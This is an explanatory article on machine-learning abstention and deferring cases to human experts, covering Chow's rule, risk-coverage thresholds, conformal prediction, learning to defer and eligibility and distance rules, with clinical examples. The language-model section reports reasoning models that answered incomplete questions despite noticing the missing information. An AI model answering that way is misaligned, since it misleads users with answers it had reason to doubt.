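# Abstaining on unusual cases and passing them to people: how it is done, and whether those cases get worse decisions

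## What abstention is, and what "worse" can mean for the cases passed on

In machine learning, abstention means that a prediction system gives no output on a case. Developers use it where a wrong output can do serious harm, especially in diagnosis but also in lending, and they commonly have a person decide the cases on which the system abstains. Rabanser (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the theory of abstention to work from 1957.

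A hospital might use a model to estimate from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. Most of the melanomas in its training photographs are dark. A patient comes in with a melanoma that has no pigment, and only a handful of the training photographs show anything like it. The software withholds its estimate and puts the patient on a dermatologist's list. The dermatologist examines the mark, perhaps orders a biopsy, and decides.

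Abstaining spares the patient an estimate based on very little evidence, but whether she is better off depends on the dermatologist. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of melanoma without pigment. If the model is bad at detecting it and the doctor is worse, it might be better to let the model predict despite its uncertainty.

### The terms

A prediction model takes measurements of a case and estimates something unknown about it. In health care, this is usually the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting on such models. Developers fit the model to training data, which are past cases with established answers, so that it can relate measurements to answers. To find out how well it works, they need separate test cases.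 Collins and colleagues say these should share no participants with the training data and should represent the population in which the model will be used.

The trial population consists of the people or cases on which someone tested the system, before or during its approved use. The groups that are rare in it may differ from those that are rare in the training data. If a group is common in the training data but missing from the trial, the model may do well on it, but nobody has evidence that it does. Including only a few members of a group provides little more evidence than including none. If the model errs on a quarter of all patients of some kind, a trial with four of them has about a one in three chance of recording no errors for that group.

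A sparse cluster is a group of similar cases of which the training or trial data hold very few. If the cases are patients, their illness may still follow a perfectly regular course. An out-of-distribution input is a case from a different distribution than the model's training and test data. It may be a reading from a broken sensor, or an object outside the model's task, such as the picture of a cat given to a dog-breed classifier in Schuster's *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024). The two categories overlap, and software may flag both for the same reason, but they call for different treatment because a broken sensor needs replacing, while the measurements of a patient from a sparse cluster may be entirely sound.

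Abstention does not determine who or what decides instead. In the ranking systems that Doku (2026) examined in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, the fallback is often a default, such as a list ordered by popularity, and no person looks at the case. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) notes that much of the research looks for the best mix of machine predictions and machine abstentions, without giving people an active part.

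Deferral is abstention in which the case passes to a person to decide. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) defines a deferring system as a model, a human expert, and a rule that sends each case to one or the other. Human adjudication is a broader term for the expert's part, covering both the people and the procedure by which they decide. That might be one clinician judging the same photograph the model had, or a panel that can order further tests.

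Two numbers usually describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases on which it gives one. They tend to pull against each other, as Rabanser describes: a system that predicts on more cases may do worse on average, and a very choosy one leaves much of the work undone. Neither number contains anything about the patients who got no prediction. To find the error rate of the whole arrangement, a hospital has to calculate

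overall error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × human error on the deferred cases

and it cannot learn the last factor by testing the model alone. Madras and colleagues argue for training and judging the model at the level of the whole arrangement, because someone must eventually decide every case, whether the model predicts or not.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A prediction can be unreliable for two different reasons, which Schuster explains with a chart of tumours. Each point on the chart is a past tumour, placed by two measurements and marked as malignant or benign. A new tumour is ambiguous if it lands among many points of both kinds, and unfamiliar if it lands far from every earlier tumour. You need the past diagnoses to recognise an ambiguous tumour, but you can recognise an unfamiliar one from the measurements alone.

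The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection" for abstention on the two sorts of case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies "novelty" to regions with little or no training data, so a sparse cluster counts as novel even if the data include a few similar cases.

Records of more tumours can fill the empty corner, but they won't separate the overlapping points if the two measurements lack the information that distinguishes malignant tumours from benign ones. Hendrickx and colleagues add that more records also won't help if developers chose a form of model too simple for the true pattern, such as a straight line where the real boundary curves.

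The distinction also matters to the person who takes over. For an ambiguous case, the obvious next step is another test that supplies what the model's measurements left out. It is harder to say in general what an unfamiliar case will need. Schuster imagines a dog classifier that was trained only on summer pictures and then receives a dog in the snow. Anyone who knows dogs will name the breed at once, because the snow is unusual only compared with the training pictures. The melanoma without pigment may be difficult for the person as well. A patient with a unique presentation makes a physician uncertain too, as Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) point out in *Second opinion needed*. A case may be rare both in a dataset and in a doctor's experience because few people have the condition.

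### An invented example

Some invented figures show how the gains and losses can fall. A clinic has 10,000 cases to decide. Of these, 9,000 are common, and on them the model errs 5% of the time and clinicians 10%. The other 1,000 lie in a sparse cluster, where the model errs 25% of the time and clinicians 15%. (A tenth of the clinic's cases is not a small group. The cluster is sparse in the data behind the model, which may have come from hospitals with a different mix of patients.)

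| Who decides | Errors, 9,000 common cases | Errors, 1,000 cluster cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide everything | 900 | 150 | 1,050 |
| The model decides everything | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| The model defers the cluster to clinicians | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| The same, but clinicians' error on the cluster rises to 20% | 450 | 200 | 650 |

Deferring the cluster gives the fewest total errors because the model and the clinicians each decide the cases on which they are more accurate. The model decides 90% of cases (its coverage) and gets 5% of those wrong (its selective risk). The overall error rate is 6%, compared with 7% if the model decided every case.

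That result assumes that clinicians handle the cluster as well as they did before the model was introduced, but they may not. They might get to these patients later or lose practice on ordinary cases, and the mix of cases that reaches them can itself lower their accuracy, as *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports from a user study. The last row of the table shows what happens if their error rate on the cluster rises from 15% to 20%. The clinic still makes far fewer errors in total than it did before the model, 650 against 1,050, but errors on the cluster rise from 150 to 200. All of that added harm falls on patients for whom the system gave no prediction. The usual figures for the system do not reflect it, since coverage is still 90% and selective risk is still 5%.

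The total could hide many more errors in the cluster. The model prevents 450 errors on the common cases, so a manager who watched only the total would see an improvement until clinicians misjudged 60% of the cluster, which would bring the clinic back to 1,050 errors.

The example is crude in some respects. It counts every error as equal, although a missed cancer usually harms a patient far more than an unnecessary follow-up test, and it treats a slow correct answer as no worse than a fast one. It also takes the model's 25% as given, but in practice a hospital would know least about that figure, because the cluster by definition has few cases to measure.

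### Three comparisons

To say that the patients in the cluster get worse decisions is to compare them with something, and the example contains three candidates.

One comparison is with the users who get predictions, and by that measure the cluster does badly even if clinicians keep up their old standard. Before the change, clinicians erred on 10% of common cases and 15% of the cluster, a gap of five percentage points. Afterwards, the error rates are 5% and 15%, so the gap has doubled because decisions on the common cases improved. If clinicians slip to 20% on the cluster, the gap is fifteen points, and a patient in the cluster is four times as likely to get a wrong answer as a patient with a common case.

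A different standard is the care that similar patients received before the model was introduced. By this standard, the cluster is no worse off at 15% but is worse off at 20%, with 50 more errors. This is the natural comparison for one of the two illustrations in Palomba and colleagues, a hospital where doctors used to diagnose everyone and a model now diagnoses some of the patients. It also underlies an argument that Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) report in *Generalization*, about a breast cancer prognosis model trained only on women. Men, who rarely get the disease, would go without its predictions, and some bioethicists hold that this is acceptable because men's care would be no worse than if women did not have the model either. The argument assumes that men's care stays as good as it was. In the invented clinic, the same assumption about the cluster is true in the third row of the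 table and false in the fourth.

The remaining comparison is with what the model would have told the patients had it not abstained. Deferral does better in both versions, because the clinicians make 150 or 200 errors on the cluster and the model would have made 250. This baseline is the natural one where automation came first. Palomba and colleagues give the example of an online platform that used to moderate all its content automatically and now sends a small part of it to people. The owners want to know what those people add to the machine's decisions.

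However, a prediction seldom goes straight to a patient. According to Collins and colleagues, clinical models are mainly used to support a clinician's decision. The real alternative to abstention may therefore be a clinician who sees a poor prediction. We can't tell from the figures in the example how often that clinician would err. The error rate could be below 15% if the prediction carries some information and the clinician knows when to discount it, or well above 15% if the clinician simply follows it.

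An argument for deferral can succeed on one of these comparisons and fail on another. If clinicians are wrong 20% of the time, a hospital can truthfully tell a patient in the cluster that the model would have been wrong more often. That answers her if she wanted the model's prediction, but not if she asks why people with her condition are misdiagnosed more often than they were last year.

The reverse can also happen. The example changes in the direction that worried Madras and colleagues if clinicians have always erred on 30% of the cluster and the other numbers stay the same. Deferral then leaves those patients with the same 300 errors as before, so the system has not harmed them relative to their earlier care. But the model's withheld predictions would have been wrong only 250 times. The clinic as a whole also does worse by deferring, with 750 errors instead of the 700 the model alone would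 make.

Statements of what patients are owed do not always specify what their care should be compared with. Goetz and colleagues ask that people whom the model excludes go to an expert clinician "to ensure an equivalent standard of care". If that means equivalent to the care they had before, the invented clinic meets the standard as long as its clinicians stay at 15%. If it means equivalent to the care of the patients who get predictions, the target is 5%, which the clinicians in the example do not reach even on common cases.

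## Rules for withholding a prediction

The invented clinic deferred every case in its cluster, which was easy because the example identified those cases in advance. A working system has to decide case by case. Most systems compute a number for each case that should track how likely the model is to be wrong, and abstain when it crosses a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

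### The cost of an error and the cost of abstaining

Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs d. The model has a probability for each label the case might have. If the system predicts a label with probability p, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that prediction is 1 − p. The most probable label is therefore the cheapest to predict. Abstaining costs d whichever label is true. The system keeps its expected cost as low as possible if it predicts only when

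1 − highest class probability ≤ d

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who set it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

With d = 0.10, one error is as bad as ten abstentions. If the model gives a mark on the skin a 0.93 probability of being benign, predicting "benign" has an expected loss of 0.07. This is less than the 0.10 loss from abstaining, so the system predicts. If the probability is 0.85, the expected loss rises to 0.15 and the system abstains.

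Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability, only an estimate that falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when abstaining costs 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. Suppose instead that abstaining costs 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9, and the model gives 0.93 to a kind of mark on which it is right only 80% of the time. The system then predicts at a true expected cost of 0.2, when it could have abstained at a cost of 0.1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

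The derivation also treats all errors as equally serious, as the clinic example did. Suppose instead that the penalty is 5 for a missed melanoma and 1 for a needless biopsy, while d stays at 0.10. For the mark that is 93% likely to be benign, the expected penalty is now 0.07 × 5 = 0.35 for answering "benign" and 0.93 for answering "melanoma". The penalty for abstaining is still 0.10, so this mark now goes to a person. The system can call a mark benign only if the probability of melanoma is 2% or less.

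### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Few hospitals could say what value d should have. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty by asking the reader to imagine assigning a numerical penalty to an autopilot's disengaging. It may be easier to set an acceptable error rate, or an acceptable workload for the people who take over. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both options. A developer can fix the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk.

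Either way, the developer needs cases with known answers that were not used in training. The model assigns a confidence to each case, and the developer sorts the cases from most to least confident. Accepting only the top tenth gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, with a coverage of 10% and the selective risk for those cases. Accepting the top fifth gives another point, and so on. If the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, the curve rises towards full coverage, because the model errs most on the cases accepted last.

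The developer can fix the coverage at 80% by setting the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on these held-out cases. To hold the error rate to a target instead, the developer picks the highest coverage on the curve that still meets the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this second method with a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets about 6.5% of them wrong when it must answer every time. They set each threshold on about 5,000 photographs and tested it on 5,000 others.

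| Target error rate | Coverage on new photographs | Error rate on those it classified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Their method allows for luck. A threshold may look good because the held-out cases happened to be easy, so the method computes an upper bound on the true error rate that fails with only a small probability δ, and accepts a threshold only if the bound is below the target. The bound is simplest when the model made no errors on the m accepted cases. It is then the value b that solves

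(1 − b)^m = δ

Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001. At that level, a developer testing a single threshold needs 688 error-free cases to establish that the error rate is below 1%. Twenty error-free cases from a sparse cluster establish only that its error rate is below 29%. Twenty cases are too few to certify the cluster on its own, so its patients are covered by a certificate based almost entirely on other patients' results. The certificate also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

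### Where the confidence comes from

A neural network that sorts cases into classes usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The simplest measure of confidence is the largest of these numbers. If the threshold is set on held-out data, this measure only has to put the cases in the right order and need not be an accurate probability. Chow's rule with a stated penalty does require accurate probabilities, so predictions with a confidence of 0.93 must be right 93% of the time.

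Developers can often correct a model's probabilities afterwards by rescaling them to match the error rates they observe, which they call calibration. But this rescaling leaves the cases in the same order, so, as Rabanser explains, it cannot fix a model that ranks its errors above its correct answers.

A different measure comes from an ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Suppose five networks give probabilities of 0.97, 0.92, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.31 that a mark is benign. Either of the first two alone would lead to a prediction at d = 0.10, but the average is 0.65, so the system abstains.

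Bayesian methods apply the same idea to every set of weights a network might have. They start with a probability distribution over the weights, update it with the training data, and average the predictions over the updated distribution. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs relatively little computation, runs the same network many times with a random part switched off each time and measures how much the output varies.

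More elaborate methods are not always better. When Geifman and El-Yaniv tested both measures at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 10% with the plain softmax score and more than 20% with dropout. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), large comparisons on image classifiers repeatedly find that simple confidence scores are hard to beat once the classifier is well trained. The paper also warns that uncertainty estimates can become much worse when the data change.

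Why would a model be confident about a case unlike anything in its training data? An invented model with one measurement makes it easy to see. It estimates the probability that a growth is malignant from its thickness t in millimetres:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − 3))

The training cases were between 1 and 5 mm thick. The model gives a probability of 50% at 3 mm and 88% at 5 mm. At 10 mm, far outside the training range, it gives 99.9%. The model's confidence rises with distance from the boundary between the classes, and an unfamiliar case can lie very far from that boundary. Softmax adds another problem because it divides all the probability among the labels the model has, so a dog-breed classifier given a picture of a cat still assigns a total of 100% to dog breeds.

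An ensemble helps if its members disagree on cases unlike the training data, but they may not. For example, five thickness models fitted to slightly different samples would all give nearly 100% at 10 mm.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of this with a model that answers questions about videos. When the model saw 18 frames from each video, a confidence threshold cut its error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% while it still answered 63.7% of the questions. When the researchers reduced the frames to 6, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and the average probability of its chosen answer rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. In this test, the error rate among the answers it gave did not change much at a fixed threshold. But a confidence threshold can't guard against missing evidence if confidence hardly changes when evidence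 is removed. Rules that measure how close a case is to earlier, tested cases are meant to address this problem.

### Conformal prediction

A different approach gives up the single label. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works on top of any model. For a guarantee of 90%, a hospital could proceed like this:

1. Set aside 99 past patients with established diagnoses who played no part in training.
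2. For each of them, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. The score is high if the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 scores from low to high and take the 90th. Say it is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis that would score 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model gives a new patient 0.93 for benign and 0.07 for melanoma, the set contains only "benign". If it gives 0.65 and 0.35, the set contains both.

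The guarantee comes from ranking the score for the new patient's true diagnosis among the other 99 scores. If she comes from the same source as the other patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes her true diagnosis. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is poor. It does require exchangeability, which means that any of the 100 patients was equally likely to be the new one.

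A system can treat a prediction set with several labels as an abstention. Rabanser describes the general form, in which the user chooses the largest set size that is still useful and the system defers cases with larger sets. Ahmed (2026), in *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting*, applies this to forecasts of asthma attacks. A set that contains both "attack" and "no attack" means that the evidence doesn't support either at the requested error level. Ahmed tested the software on partly simulated data and doesn't claim that it works for patients.

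The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, so the error rate among cases that get a single prediction can be higher than 10%. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one of two possible diagnoses, and 400 of them get a set with both. Those 400 sets always contain the truth, so all 100 misses that the guarantee allows can fall on the 600 patients who got a single diagnosis, an error rate of one in six. (Papers on conformal prediction call the share of sets that contain the truth "coverage". Elsewhere the word can mean the share of cases that get a prediction.) *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a more general method, conformal risk control, which also assumes exchangeability. It can bound the average of other kinds of loss, including one that penalizes abstentions as well as errors.

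Averages are a problem for a sparse cluster. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 92% of a group that makes up nine tenths of patients, and for 72% of the remaining tenth. Overall,

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%

The hospital has met its target exactly, but 28% of patients in the small group get a set of diagnoses that omits the true one, compared with 8% of the other patients.

The hospital could run the procedure separately for the small group, but it would need past patients from that group. With eight or fewer, even the highest score is not enough to support a 90% guarantee, so the procedure has to include every diagnosis, which in effect means abstaining on the whole group. With nine patients, the procedure can use the highest score. That gives 90% on average over all the sets of nine patients the hospital might have drawn. For the nine it actually has, there is a 13% chance (0.8 to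 the ninth power) that the true figure for the group is below 80%.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention. If a person then decides the case, most of that price is the chance that the person gets it wrong, and people are better at some cases than at others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this in principle by letting the cost vary from case to case. Madras and colleagues say what the varying cost should be: the person's own expected loss, plus a charge for handling the case. The system should then predict only if

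model's expected error ≤ person's expected error + handling cost

Suppose the model has a 25% chance of error on a case, and each deferral carries a handling penalty of 2%, so that fifty deferrals count as much as one error. If the clinician errs on 20% of such cases, the expected loss from deferring is 22% and the system should defer. If the clinician errs on 24%, the expected loss rises to 26% and the system should predict, because the clinician's slightly better accuracy doesn't offset the handling penalty. Chow's rule with d = 0.10 would abstain in both situations.

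Madras and colleagues build this comparison into training. The system tries to minimise the loss of the whole arrangement, summed over the training cases:

L = Σ [ (1 − s) × ℓ(Y, M) + s × ℓ(Y, D) + s × γ ]

For each case, Y is the true answer, M is the model's prediction and D is the person's decision. The switch s is 0 if the system predicts and 1 if it defers. The function ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and γ is the penalty for having a person handle the case. If the person is equally reliable on every case, ℓ(Y, D) is constant and the formula reduces to a fixed penalty for abstaining, which is Chow's setting.

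A simple rule sets two thresholds on the model's output and passes any case that falls between them to a person. This rule cannot allow for a person who does badly on a particular group, because it uses only the model's output. In a fuller version, a second network uses the case's other features to estimate the probability that deferring is the better choice, and the system defers when that probability is above 50%.

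The experiments used records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending, and records of patients to predict an index of how many other illnesses they had. Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision-makers with separate networks that had a piece of information the model lacked. One simulated decision-maker was accurate but ignored fairness, and another was strongly biased. They made a third inconsistent by flipping its decisions with 30% probability for younger defendants in the first dataset and for men in the second.

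With the inconsistent decision-maker, the system that learned to defer was more accurate at every rate of deferral than one with a fixed penalty for abstaining. The best versions also beat both the model alone and the less accurate decision-maker alone. They did so by deferring more cases from the group on which the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the other group. The researchers also divided people into four groups by two traits, and the most accurate systems overall had the highest accuracy on whichever group fared worst. With the biased decision-maker, the system deferred at different rates for the two groups it was supposed to treat alike, which offset part of the bias.

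These results show that the method can find a weakness that is large, follows a recorded trait such as age or sex, and affects a big share of the data. The simulation also supplied a decision and a true answer for every training case, but real organisations rarely have either. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, use the example of fraud detection, where analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones that were hardest for the model. Nobody knows what the analysts would have decided about the other 95%. A developer can guess from the reviewed purchases, but the guess is poorly supported because those purchases are a different kind of case. The true answers are also incomplete, because when an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

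Leitão and colleagues also object to training the model and the switch together, because the model then specialises in the cases it keeps and becomes useless on those it passes on. It can't stand in for the analysts if they are suddenly unavailable, and its estimates on those cases are too poor to use as advice. Training the model first and the switch afterwards would avoid this.

The missing data are a serious problem for a sparse cluster. The method improves on Chow's rule by using the person's error rate, which in a sparse cluster comes from very few verified decisions. Suppose a hospital has checked 25 of its clinicians' decisions on the cluster and found five errors. The error rate is 20%, and with the numbers above the system should defer. If one more of those decisions had been wrong, the rate would be 24%, and the system should instead predict for every later patient in the cluster.

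When the two options are that close, choosing the wrong one does little harm. But five errors in 25 decisions are compatible with a true error rate from about 7% to 41%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 41%, the expected loss is 43% for deferring and 25% for predicting. To distinguish 20% from the break-even point of 23% with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 680 verified decisions, more than a sparse cluster would contain. The model's 25% is just as uncertain if it is based on as few cases.

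A network that learns when to defer won't show this uncertainty. It has to estimate the clinicians' accuracy on the cluster from similar cases in the data. If the clinicians are very good at diagnosing melanomas with pigment, the network may well treat them as good at diagnosing those without it, and defer. That could be right, but there are too few recorded decisions to tell.

### Abstention in language models

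A language model can abstain by replying that a question lacks the information needed to answer it, without needing a threshold that turns doubt into abstention. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of abstention in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The researchers gave the models questions with essential information missing. Many were mathematics problems without a necessary premise, and others came from history, science and medical diagnosis. A second language model read the intermediate steps and judged whether they identified the missing information, and human annotators checked its judgements.

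One model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, identified the gap in 45.3% of the questions but abstained on only 18.6%. The other, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, identified it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both gave a definite answer in about 60% of the cases where their reasoning steps had identified what was missing. A patient who leaves out a symptom or a current medicine could then get advice based on an invented one.

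Gu and colleagues tried three remedies. In the prompt, they told the models to check first whether the information was complete. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to train the models on both complete and incomplete questions. Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to state first whether the question can be answered, and to stop there if it cannot. The table shows how often the models abstained on incomplete questions and, in brackets, how often they answered complete ones correctly.

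| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.6% (91.8%) | 21.1% (97.5%) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 52.7% (89.1%) | 65.8% (94.0%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.7% (90.3%) | 63.6% (96.1%) |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% (86.8%) | 72.4% (93.4%) |

With Judge-Then-Solve, the models almost always withhold an answer once they identify that a question is incomplete. Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, nearly always because it had not identified what was missing. The drawback is that the two models now give no answer to 7.6% and 5.3% of the complete questions. An instruction alone, which is easy to try, gave Qwen most of the improvement. Both are fairly small models from 2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave quite differently.

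The training rewards contain an implicit version of d. Abstaining earns 1 if the question is incomplete and −1 if it is complete. Answering earns 1 if the question is complete and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. For a model that gets 90% of complete questions right, abstaining has the higher expected reward only if the question is at least 66% likely to be incomplete. The model also has no incentive to abstain on a complete question that is too hard for it, since a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns −1. A model trained this way learns to report missing information, which is only one of the reasons for passing a case to a person.

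A component outside the language model can also decide when to abstain. In Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a language model splits a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate program then compares each condition with the published evidence, and the system abstains if the resulting confidence is below a threshold. Across six language models, accuracy without abstention varied little, but abstaining on low-confidence claims cut errors substantially. However, the confidence comes only from the condition with the clearest evidence, so a claim can pass the threshold even when another condition has no evidence.

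External thresholds can also fail when the cases change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested them on decision systems built from language models, using 27 combinations of changed data and training run for each target error rate. In one set-up, the thresholds had been fitted only to ordinary data. With a target of 10%, the average error rate was 5.3%, but 4 of the 27 tests exceeded the target. Eight tests exceeded a target of 20%. None exceeded a target of 5%, because the system then abstained on almost every changed case.

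## Limiting predictions to cases like those in the trial

The thresholds described so far mostly depend on the model's confidence, which can stay high on cases unlike any in its training data. A similarity rule allows a prediction only if the case is similar enough to those in the trial, regardless of the model's confidence.

The invented thickness model gave a growth 10 mm thick a 99.9% probability of being malignant, although its training cases were all between 1 and 5 mm. Suppose its trial covered the same range and the model was right 95% of the time. The prediction for the 10 mm growth may well be right if the risk keeps rising with thickness, but growths that thick might instead be a harmless kind of tumour that never occurs among thinner ones. The trial included no growths that thick, so the 95% is evidence only about growths of 1 to 5 mm. A similarity rule will therefore withhold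 an unknown number of correct predictions.

Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, write that a method able to flag every case outside a model's scope would solve much of the safety problem. A good model performs as expected on the vast majority of cases, and a hospital can usually review the few others by hand.

Goetz and colleagues divide the candidate methods into two families. Sample-centric selection applies criteria to the data, either when developers assemble the training set or when a new patient arrives. Model-centric selection uses a model to pick out doubtful cases, through either the prediction model's own uncertainty or a separate detector of out-of-distribution inputs. Goetz and colleagues place these detectors where the two families overlap, because they can also screen cases before any prediction. The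 strictest option is to apply the criteria used to select the data to each new patient and reject anyone who does not match. Goetz and colleagues suggest this option for high-risk clinical uses, if it is compatible with usefulness and fairness.

They also warn that a method for selecting cases can fail in the same way as the prediction model. If it does not work on unfamiliar patients, it gives no protection to the patients who most need it. They therefore advise against relying on model-centric methods alone in medium- and high-risk uses, and want a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient.

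### Written eligibility criteria

The simplest similarity rule is a list of conditions that staff check before they use the model. IDx-DR software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. The US Food and Drug Administration's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the software to adults with diabetes who haven't been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. In Europe, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* excludes people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. If the software can't produce a result after staff have followed the imaging and troubleshooting instructions, they should refer the patient to an eye care provider.

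The manufacturer and the regulator set these limits, and anyone can read them. The check doesn't depend on the model, and it can use information that the model lacks, such as a patient's report of floaters, which a detector working only from the photograph might miss.

However, the criteria can't exclude people for an unlisted trait, and they do nothing if users ignore them. For example, INFLUENCE is a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people used it to choose the initial treatment, which it wasn't designed for, and that this led to inadequate recommendations.

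Criteria can also be somewhat arbitrary. Goetz and colleagues point out that researchers often exclude patients with "too many" missing values, but choose the cut-off at their own discretion, so it varies greatly between studies. They add that the groups on which a model is unreliable may not match familiar categories such as sex, age or ethnicity, and are often defined by a combination of them. A short list of criteria will probably miss such groups.

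### Eligible patients can still differ from trial patients

In *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether cancer drug trials' results apply to everyone who meets the trials' criteria. They recreated 11 trials from the records of about 280 US cancer clinics, using a method they call TrialTranslator. They studied the effects of treatments, not whether a diagnostic model stays accurate, so their results apply to similarity rules only by analogy.

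For each trial, Orcutt and colleagues selected patients who had received one of the two treatments under comparison and who met the trial's key criteria for type of cancer, stage in the sequence of treatments and biological markers. A machine-learning model then sorted these patients into thirds by their predicted risk of death, using information such as age, weight loss and blood results. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the two treatment groups and compared survival with the trial's published results.

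Among high-risk patients on the new treatment, median survival averaged 62% below the trial figure. The typical gain in median survival from the treatment also fell short of the published gain, by 2.3 months for low-risk patients, 4.2 for medium-risk and 5.7 for high-risk. In one lung cancer trial, KEYNOTE-189, the published median survival was 22.0 months with the new treatment and 10.6 without it. Among high-risk patients in the clinic records, it was 5.1 months with the treatment and 4.7 without it.

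Stricter criteria hardly changed this. When Orcutt and colleagues applied the trials' full eligibility rules, more than 90% of low-risk patients still qualified, compared with only about 60% of high-risk patients. But the estimated gain in median survival stayed within three months of the earlier estimate in 31 of 33 comparisons. High-risk patients who met every criterion still did worse than expected from the published results.

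Some of the gap is unsurprising, because the high-risk patients were those a model predicted would die sooner, and people with shorter survival have fewer months to gain. The recreated trials also didn't fully match the originals. With the full criteria, the estimated treatment effect fell within the original trial's margin of error in only 5 of the 11, and unrecorded differences between patients may have distorted the results. Even low-risk patients gained less than the trials reported, which suggests that part of the shortfall is unrelated to risk. In one prostate cancer trial, the pattern reversed, with high-risk patients gaining 11.7 months, close to the published 13.6, and low-risk patients gaining nothing.

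The differences between risk groups are still a good reason to doubt that eligibility is enough. Orcutt and colleagues suggest that doctors may recruit patients with better prospects whatever the written criteria. Similarly, a trial of the skin model might admit any adult with a suspicious mark but recruit almost entirely people whose marks have pigment. A patient with a pigmentless melanoma would then pass the eligibility check, although the trial had hardly tested the model on anyone like her.

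### Distance from earlier cases

A distance rule compares the patient's measurements with those of earlier patients, so it can catch differences that nobody thought to write down. The developer first has to decide how to combine measurements in different units. Suppose the growths in the trial had an average thickness of 3 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the patients an average age of 55 with a standard deviation of 15 years. A 5 mm growth on a 55-year-old is two standard deviations from the average, and so is a 3 mm growth on an 85-year-old. A 5 mm growth on an 85-year-old is farther out, at

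√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

The widely used Mahalanobis distance works this way but also accounts for measurements that rise and fall together, so a tall person with a low weight can count as unusual even if many people in the data are as tall and many are as light. A density rule instead measures how many earlier cases lie nearby. It can flag a case in an empty gap between two groups, even if the case is close to the overall average.

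Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a rule of this type into COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour, the system does the following:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a shorter list of numbers.
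2. The system compares this list with two reference sets from past patients, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of members that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
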